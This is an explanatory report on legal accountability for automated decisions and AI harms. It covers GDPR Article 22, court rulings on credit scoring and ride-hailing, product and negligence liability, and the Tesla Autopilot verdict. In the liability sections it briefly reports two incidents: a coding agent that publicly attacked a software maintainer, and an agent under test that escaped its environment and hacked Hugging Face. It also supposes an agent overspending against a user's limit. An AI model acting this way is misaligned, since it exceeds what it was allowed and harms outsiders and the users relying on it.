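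European law protects people from some decisions made without a human, whereas in *Pintarich* the absence of human thought meant that there was no decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as a ban with exceptions, so a person doesn't have to object for it to apply.

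The first condition is that there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court has read it broadly enough to include calculating a score, so there can be a decision even if no official reached a conclusion.

The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token human gesture doesn't exempt a decision, since a literal reading would let a bank escape the article by having a clerk click "approve". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who only types an applicant's income into a form hasn't taken part in the loan decision.

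Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Most online advertising does not have such an effect, though an advertisement that exploits somebody's debts might.

Even when all the conditions are met, an organization may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that validly uses the contract exception can therefore refuse a loan in a second, as long as the applicant can ask for a human to review the refusal afterwards. That review is an appeal, and it has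 all the limits that appeals had in Michigan.

### When does advice become a decision?

Software at one company often makes a recommendation that a person at another company turns into a refusal. In the case the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

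The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as having made a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would not have had to explain the score to the applicant because it would not have made a decision.

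This changes how the law treats a recommending system. A score has no effect until a lender acts on it, but the court considered how lenders usually act. It did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 after weighing the score against income and savings. The first bank may be drawing strongly on the score, or its officers may read every file carefully and refuse 97 because low scorers usually have other problems. Like override rates, agreement rates can't show whether a person exercised any judgment. It would help to know what happened to applicants whose scores were low by mistake.

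In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed the human review itself in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 Uber's claim that members of a specialist team had examined the cases, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not established the staff's qualifications. Nor had anyone shown that the staff spoke to the drivers before closing the accounts.

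The two rulings differed mainly in how much proof each court demanded from Uber. This matters because a driver can't see how long an employee looked at a file or whether the employee was allowed to disagree with the software. If drivers had to prove that the review was nominal, almost none could win. In its companion rulings, the court also ordered Uber to explain how software set fares and matched drivers with passengers. The rulings against Ola covered fraud scores and automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

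In Australia, human assessors interview older people who need care at home and enter the answers into a tool that classifies how much support each person will get. The assessors cannot override the tool, and it has classified some people for less support after their health worsened, iTnews reports. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by March 2026. Under the European guidelines, the assessors' role would probably not count as human involvement in the decision, even though they meet each person. The Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported.

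### What explanation does the person get?

To contest a decision, a person has to know what was wrong with it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but companies and their customers have long disagreed about what this means. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

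The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 600, and an applicant gets 580. It would help her to learn that the software recorded eight months at her current address, and that two years would have raised her score to 604. She would learn almost nothing from a table of 200 weights. If she has lived there for three years, she has found the error and can prove it with a lease. If eight months is correct, she at least knows what would change the result. In either case, she still doesn't know whether the lender should have a rule that judges people by how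 often they move.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't favor trade secrets in every case. This is a fair compromise, but someone refused a €10 phone contract may need a ruling from a regulator or judge before they learn why.

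### The temptation to add a clerk

Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions give organizations a reason to add a human reviewer, and the cheapest one will do if nobody checks the reviewer's work. Suppose the large lender that decides 10,000 applications a day refuses 1,000 of them. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each refusal needs less than three hours a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours a day, or the work of 21 full-time officers. If either arrangement exempts the lender from the rules, it has little reason to pay for the officers. Applicants might then be worse off than with no reviewer, because they would lose the right to an explanation and get only a cursory review in return.

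Legislators have tried two main remedies. One defines what a real reviewer does, and the other gives people rights whether or not a human took part in the decision.

| Rules | When they apply | How they guard against nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Guidelines require authority and competence to change the result; a score can count as the decision |
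| UK, 2025 Act | Serious decisions with no "meaningful human involvement" | Organizations must consider how far profiling produced the decision |
| California | Serious decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The reviewer must understand the output, analyze it with other relevant information and have authority to change the result |
| EU platform work | Systems that take or support decisions about platform workers | Rights apply even if a human made the final decision |
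| Australia, disability scheme | Programs acting under listed provisions | Existing review rights apply whether a human or a program decided |

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. It generally allows automated decisions that the old rule restricted, except those using sensitive data such as health records. But organizations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act's text refers to "meaningful" human involvement, a standard the EU has only in guidelines, but it mostly leaves others to work out what "meaningful" means. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

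California's privacy regulator describes the human reviewer in more detail. From January 2027, businesses that use software to make significant decisions on matters such as lending, housing and jobs must give people notice, information about the software's logic and, in many cases, a right to opt out. A business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. A clerk who spends ten seconds on a loan file would fail California's test for human involvement, since nobody can analyze the file in that time, but the applicant wouldn't know how long the clerk spent. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human decide, but the regulator dropped this provision after businesses objected. As a result, the rules don't cover a business whose qualified officer reads the file and still defers to the software out of automation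 bias.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, depends much less on this test. It protects people such as delivery riders and drivers, and covers systems that "take or support" decisions about them, so a company can't avoid giving an explanation by adding a clerk. Workers can ask for a review of a decision and should get an answer within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or close an account, but a company could give that job to someone who approves whatever the software recommends. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring companies to train their overseers and give them the authority to override the software, and by protecting them from dismissal for using it. Few other laws have addressed reviewers' fear of their own employer, which the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment described.

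Australia's disability law has a similar strength, because a person's review rights are the same whoever made the decision. But the memorandum says that a program that only helps an official decide, for example by recommending an outcome, generally needs no special authority. An agency could therefore avoid publishing a procedure for a difficult judgment by having the computer recommend a result and an official accept it. Brennan and colleagues propose closing this gap by allowing external review of any decision that automation "materially influenced", if the same decision by a human would have been open to review.

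That is the better approach for most rights. Explanations and appeals are useful to a refused applicant even if an officer spent an hour on the file, and if the law grants them in every serious case, nobody has a reason to stage a review. The drawback is that organizations must explain many more decisions, including some where software played a trivial part. A legislator could reduce this burden by covering only serious effects, as all of these laws already do in some form.

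### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. It would also allow automation to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception may have to explain why its officers couldn't make the decision themselves.

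The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the new structure. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that the next draft kept the ban with limited exceptions and moved the point about necessity into the preamble, which guides how courts read the article. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the law now depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

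The change to "necessary" would make it easier to remove loan officers, but it might also reduce human review that exists in name only. A lender that can't rely on the contract exception has to obtain explicit consent, find a law that authorizes the automation or involve a person in the decision. Adding a clerk is often the easiest option. If the exception became easier to use, more lenders could automate openly, and they would then owe applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result. Whether applicants gained would depend on how many used those rights.

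### Do people use their rights?

Few people challenge such decisions, judging by American health insurance, which has some of the best data on appeals. The health policy research group KFF found that private insurers running Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older and disabled Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed. The proportions were nearly the same in 2024. Among plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov, insurers denied about 73 million claims from in-network providers in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of these denials, and insurers upheld 56 percent of those they reconsidered.

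About four out of five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, which doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Appeals reversed about 9.6 percent of all denials and upheld about 2.1 percent. Nobody knows how the other 88.3 percent would have turned out on appeal. If all of those had been appealed, the total share reversed could have been anything from 9.6 to 97.9 percent. The true figure is surely well inside that range, but the appeal data don't show where.

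In 2023, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing facilities and that the program had an error rate of 90 percent. The families base that figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, but they also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People who appeal are a small, self-selected group, so their reversal rate is very weak evidence about the other denials. UnitedHealth replies that the program helps staff and families plan care and doesn't decide coverage, which is the same argument SCHUFA made.

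The figures also don't separate denials by software from denials by people. Insurers rejected claims, and patients failed to appeal, long before anyone used AI. Doctors also sign some denials with very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna has defended the system as a way to pay for routine care faster. If those denials appeared in KFF's data, they would look the same as denials by a doctor who had read the whole file.

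The figures do show that an insurer can't treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its decisions are right. They also suggest that help matters when a person challenges a decision. Doctors' offices file many Medicare Advantage appeals, usually while the patient is still waiting for treatment. On HealthCare.gov plans, the denial often comes after the treatment, and the patient has to deal with the bill alone. The Uber and Ola drivers also had help, from a union and a group that specializes in workers' data rights.

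To learn whether automation makes denials worse, an insurer or regulator would have to record how each denial was made, then reexamine a random sample that includes unappealed cases. Michigan's unemployment agency came close to doing this when it reviewed its unappealed fraud findings. It reversed findings made by the computer about twice as often as those that had gone to an investigator.

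## Who pays when a machine acts and someone is hurt?

An appeal can restore a lost benefit, but someone who breaks a leg needs compensation. If a robot delivering a restaurant's food knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can't sue the robot, because it isn't a legal person. They have to show that someone else owes them compensation, such as the restaurant that sent the robot or the company that built it.

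### What the injured person has to prove

Most claims against a stranger rest on negligence, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists its four elements: duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. The restaurant owes people on the sidewalk a duty of reasonable care. It breaches that duty if it does less than a sensible restaurant would, for instance by ignoring complaints that the robot doesn't stop for wheelchairs. The breach must have caused the injury, which usually means the pedestrian would not have been hurt without it. The injury must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, such as a broken leg on a busy sidewalk.

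A restaurant that chose a well-tested robot, maintained it and followed up complaints has probably not breached its duty of care, so it would owe no damages for negligence, however badly the robot hurt someone.

Under strict liability, a victim can recover for harm without proving carelessness. For products, this liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, and the court examines the product instead of the company's conduct. A pedestrian hurt by a robot still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This can be nearly as hard as proving carelessness, because many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A robot that injures one person per million trips isn't necessarily defective.

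### When a person acts on the machine's advice

Even a careless company can escape liability if somebody else's decision came between its mistake and the harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that under English law, people usually pay only for loss that would not have happened without their conduct, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation. An intervening act is a later free act, usually by a person. A knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but the criminal's decision to do so normally relieves the manufacturer of liability.

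A developer may be liable even when a human makes the final decision. Suppose software marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and both have missed a cancer. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. According to A&O Shearman, the developer may owe one too, if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The developer will argue that a trained person looked at the same scan, but that argument is weaker when the error was hard to see.

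In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a woman's breast implant had ruptured, and the manufacturer argued that warning patients was the surgeon's job. The Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable because it had not told surgeons what it knew about ruptures. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, cites the case as an example of how liability might divide between a doctor and a supplier.

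If software diagnoses patients without a radiologist, its developer can no longer blame the radiologist for errors. But an injured patient also loses a potential defendant who has professional duties and malpractice insurance.

Removing an employee can weaken a claim in another way. If the restaurant's human courier carelessly cycles into the pedestrian, the restaurant has to pay even if it hired and trained the courier perfectly. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this rule, called vicarious liability, can't apply to an AI system's failures because it requires a person who committed the wrong. If a robot replaces the courier, the pedestrian must prove that the restaurant itself was careless or that the robot was defective, so compensation for the same collision may be harder to get.

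### The UK taskforce's answer

Few courts have ruled on such claims. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how English law would probably handle them. Its main conclusion about systems that act autonomously, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for the harm they cause "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability also depends heavily on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

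The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child. Mandagere explains that a child's act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even if the child acted deliberately. An adult who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach can't escape liability by saying that the child chose to fire it. But the comparison is less helpful to victims in another way, because English law doesn't make parents pay for everything their children do. Somebody hurt by a child still has to show that an adult was careless.

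Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. But more autonomous systems are also harder to predict, and A&O Shearman says the taskforce concedes that courts may struggle to impose liability when a system is highly autonomous unless they develop the law further.

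The outcome may depend on how generally a court describes the act. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write blog posts and hadn't read this one. Anyone who lets software publish unread posts can foresee that one of them might defame somebody, even if nobody could have predicted this particular post. The taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind" supports the broader description, which also seems fairer, because a developer could otherwise escape liability for almost anything by building a less predictable system. Yao accepts that broad foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between the operator and the developer.

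The same reasoning applies to an incident from the month of the statement, in which an OpenAI agent undergoing a cybersecurity test got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* suggests that courts would be unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer. OpenAI might not have foreseen the agent's route, but it could hardly argue that this kind of act was unforeseeable, because it was testing the agent's ability to hack.

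The taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent. A user who is hurt after ignoring the system's warnings, or after failing to step in when errors first appeared, may be found contributorily negligent, which can reduce their compensation but not eliminate it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

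Poor records can also count against a company. Mandagere notes that if no one can reconstruct why a system acted as it did because the developer failed to log inputs it should have logged, a court may read the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. When the cause can't be established scientifically, courts have occasionally accepted proof that a defendant materially increased the risk, as they did for workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos.

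Some organizations can't pass their duties on to a supplier. A hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS) may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool, even if the trust took every reasonable precaution, and then seek a contribution from the developer. This helps patients, who know which hospital treated them but may never have heard of the company whose software it used.

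### Where the loss stays with the victim

The taskforce's statement doesn't bind any court. It also leaves out deliberate harm and the use of AI by public authorities, so it would not have helped people like the benefit claimants in Michigan or Australia.

Its most important limit is that the law it describes is based mainly on fault. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the risk of harm "lies where it falls", in the words Freshfields quotes, so the victim bears it. Britain's strict liability for defective products covers AI built into a physical object, such as a robot, but probably not software supplied alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this rule.

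Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the feared gap is more theoretical than real. He pointed out that somebody always decides to deploy the AI, and that courts found a way to compensate people with mesothelioma. But the asbestos cases resolve only part of the worry, because they helped workers who had already proved that their employers were careless but couldn't prove whose asbestos caused the disease. If a company tested and deployed its software sensibly, someone hurt by that software can't prove carelessness.

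### California bars one excuse

California has ruled out the argument that the machine's own decision was the intervening act. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed somebody from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

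If the restaurant's robot knocked down a pedestrian in Los Angeles, the restaurant could not argue that the robot had chosen its own path. It could still argue that it had taken ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen such a collision, or that the manufacturer was mostly to blame. The pedestrian would have to prove every element of negligence or a defect in the robot, as before.

AB 316 therefore changes less than it might appear to. Even without it, American courts probably would not have accepted "the machine did it" as a complete defense, since nobody would accept that excuse from the owner of a runaway truck. The law saves claimants the cost of litigating the point, but Yao observes that it leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer, which will be the main dispute in most of these cases.

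### The EU treats software as a product

The EU has gone further for some victims. It updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs in the cloud, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Someone injured by a defective medical app could claim from its developer without proving carelessness. A product can be defective because of what it learned after its sale, and a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. English law may discourage developers from sending out safety updates, because doing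 so may make them more likely to have assumed a duty of care, according to A&O Shearman.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a delivery robot swerving into a wall. If a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that may matter a great deal for systems whose developers can't fully explain them.

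These rights cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or personal data. They don't cover purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy, or damage to property used only for business. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, or an AI agent deletes a company's business database, the directive gives the victim no right to compensation. Other laws may help, but many of the harms described so far, such as false welfare debts and lost bookings, fall outside the EU's most generous liability rules.

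The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 dealt with claims based on fault, which can be brought against the company that uses a system as well as the one that built it. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved that a company broke a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

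On October 22, 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists called the withdrawal a mistake, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, where the manufacturer pays. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, is already a full rulebook.

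That reply doesn't address compensation. A regulator can fine a company under the AI Act, but the money doesn't go to the person the company hurt. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. An agent that breaks out during a test may not be part of any product on the market, and the company it hacks can't claim compensation under a directive written for injured individuals. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says several members of the Parliament see these incidents as evidence of gaps that leave European businesses exposed.

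### One crash with a driver

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

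The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pretrial evidence, much of which supported Tesla's argument that McGee was to blame. He admitted he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. The victims' own experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

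But the car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, and the car didn't brake or sound a warning. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on this two-lane country road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then drive. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his access.

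Mary Cummings, one of the experts, argued that Tesla's poor warnings had made McGee overconfident and therefore more careless. The judge let the jury hear this opinion. If she is right, McGee's inattention resulted partly from how Tesla had designed and presented the system, so it is hard to treat as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

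Those figures imply total losses of about $129 million, of which McGee's share would be about $86 million. He had settled with the victims before the trial, but hardly any driver could pay that much. Besides protecting the company's reputation, blaming the human can therefore shift most of the bill to someone who can't pay it.

Bystanders share none of the blame, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla.

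The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief arguing that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

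### The same crash without one

Suppose the car had been driving itself in Britain, with nobody required to watch the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a car as self-driving if it drives legally and safely enough without human monitoring. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over if it gives them proper notice. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

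The rule about who pays comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act builds on. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people hurt. Under this rule, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo would have to prove that the car caused the crash while driving itself, but not that there was a defect or that anyone was careless. It would not matter that the person in the driver's seat was looking for a phone.

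The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The two companies would still have to argue about sensors and braking software, perhaps for years, but both would have engineers and lawyers, and the victims would already have their money.

| Where and how the crash happens | Who pays the bystanders | What they have to prove | Effect of the distracted driver |
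|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, driver assistance | Driver and manufacturer, each for their own share | Driver's carelessness; a defect in the car | Reduces the manufacturer's share |
| Britain, driver assistance | Driver's insurer | Driver's carelessness | Is the basis of the claim |
| Britain, self-driving | Car's insurer | The car caused the crash while driving itself | None |
| EU, claim against the manufacturer | Manufacturer, in full | A defect in the car, with help from presumptions | None for the bystanders |

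The British bystanders would probably get paid either way, because drivers must carry insurance with no upper limit for injuries, and McGee's carelessness would be easy to prove. The insurer-first rule helps most when nobody was careless. It also covers the person in the driver's seat, who can't claim under the ordinary rules for a crash that was entirely their own fault.

In the EU, a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim. If the bystanders proved a defect, they could collect full compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his share. A European court would be unlikely to award anything like $129 million, let alone punitive damages, but the manufacturer would bear the loss if the driver couldn't pay.

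### Advice and diagnosis in medicine

American medical law distinguishes software that a clinician can check from software that replaces the clinician's judgment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review their basis and isn't meant to rely primarily on the software. A program that flags two drugs as a dangerous combination and shows the published evidence could qualify. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, even if a radiologist also reads every image.

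For exempt software, the clinician is the main safeguard and will probably be the main defendant if the advice is wrong. But the exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons for the advice, and developers don't have to show that busy clinicians actually do so. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that time pressure makes people defer to software. The clinician is therefore a weak safeguard in an emergency, when a mistake may be hardest to undo.

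Software that diagnoses on its own needs the regulator's permission first. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first system to screen for an eye disease without a specialist interpreting the result. It examines photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas and tells a primary care office whether to refer the patient. In a study of 900 patients at 10 sites, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease, so it missed about one in eight patients who needed a specialist. It correctly identified 89.5 percent of patients whose disease was mild or absent.

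A doctor who orders an autonomous retinal test may be unable to read the photograph themselves, so it makes little sense to blame them for a missed case. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it. The company behind IDx-DR, one such system, has said it carries malpractice insurance.

Regulation can also protect a developer from patients' lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. IDx-DR went through a less demanding process, so the same protection is less certain to apply. If it did, a patient with a missed diagnosis might have no negligent doctor to sue and no way to sue the developer.

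### Who can make the machine more careful?

Liability affects how many victims there are as well as who pays them, because people try to avoid accidents they will have to pay for. They can act more carefully or act less often, a distinction the economist Steven Shavell drew in an influential 1980 article.

Suppose the delivery robot injures one person in every 100,000 trips and the average injury costs $200,000 (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $2 a trip. Better braking, which only the developer can install, would cost 50 cents a trip and halve the risk, saving $1 a trip.

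If the restaurants that rent the robots have to pay for injuries, they will cancel any trip whose profit is below $2. There will be fewer injuries, but each remaining trip will be as dangerous as before. If the developer has to pay, it will install the brakes, because spending 50 cents a trip saves it $1. It will then pass on costs of $1.50 a trip, so trips with a profit between $1.50 and $2 become worthwhile again. With a million trips above $2 and another 300,000 in that range, there will be 10 injuries a year if the restaurants pay and 6.5 if the developer pays, despite the extra trips.

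Under a negligence rule, the developer would also install the brakes, because leaving out such a cheap precaution would be careless. But once it had installed them, it would owe nothing for the injuries that still happened. The price of a trip would leave out the remaining $1 of expected harm, so restaurants would order some trips that do more damage than they are worth. This is the main economic argument for strict liability on whoever controls the machine's behavior.

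Restaurants that had to pay for injuries could in principle give developers a reason to make safer robots. If they could tell which robots were safer, they would pay up to $1 more per trip for better brakes, and the developer would profit by selling them. That might work for a taxi company buying a fleet with published crash figures. It works badly when buyers can't judge safety or have no bargaining power. A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on top of large AI models as a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but possibly unable to recover the cost from the model's developer. When they can't recover it, the cost falls on a company that can't retrain the model that made the mistake, and the developer has less reason to do so.

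Almost all users have some influence, however. The restaurant can't improve the brakes, but it can keep the robot away from a school at closing time, and somebody who runs an AI agent can refuse it access to a payment account. A sensible rule would leave users responsible for those choices.

One objection to making developers pay is that it could delay machines that are safer than people. If driverless cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests, every year of delay means more deaths. Strict liability alone shouldn't cause that delay, since the maker of a safer car has fewer injuries to pay for. But manufacturers are held to a harsher standard if they pay for every crash while human drivers pay only when careless. An unpredictable bill also deters a company more than a large one it can budget for, so the objection applies more strongly to the $200 million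 in punitive damages against Tesla than to the $42.6 million in compensation. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a group of business associations led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

Yao also describes the opposite danger, that victims may go uncompensated if there is no workable way to divide fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would avoid this problem by replacing arguments about causation with strict-liability or no-fault schemes for particular industries. These schemes would make costs more predictable, but one that charged every developer the same amount would give none of them a reason to make their systems safer.

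Liability also fails to deter a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $5,000 a year on a precaution that would remove the risk. Britain reduces this problem for cars by requiring insurance before they go on the road.

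Finally, some users stay careless whatever the legal penalty. McGee risked his own life each time he looked away from the road, and he still collected 23 strikeouts. The threat of higher damages probably would not have changed his behavior. According to the court's order, he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But in the preceding three months, Tesla had a record of his inattention and could have permanently locked him out of Autopilot.

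## Who is bound by what an AI agent does for its user?

An AI agent can cost its user money without injuring anybody. Suppose a traveler in Chicago tells one to book a flight to Denver for under $300, leaving in five days. She gives it her bank login and debit card details and goes to bed. By morning the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket for $1,140, although other airlines had seats for less than $200. She never agreed to that fare, but the airline sold the seat at its advertised price and intends to keep the money.

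She will probably have to pay. Choosing a well-reviewed agent and giving it a sensible instruction won't help her, because contracts bind people regardless of how careful they were.

### Why the ticket is valid

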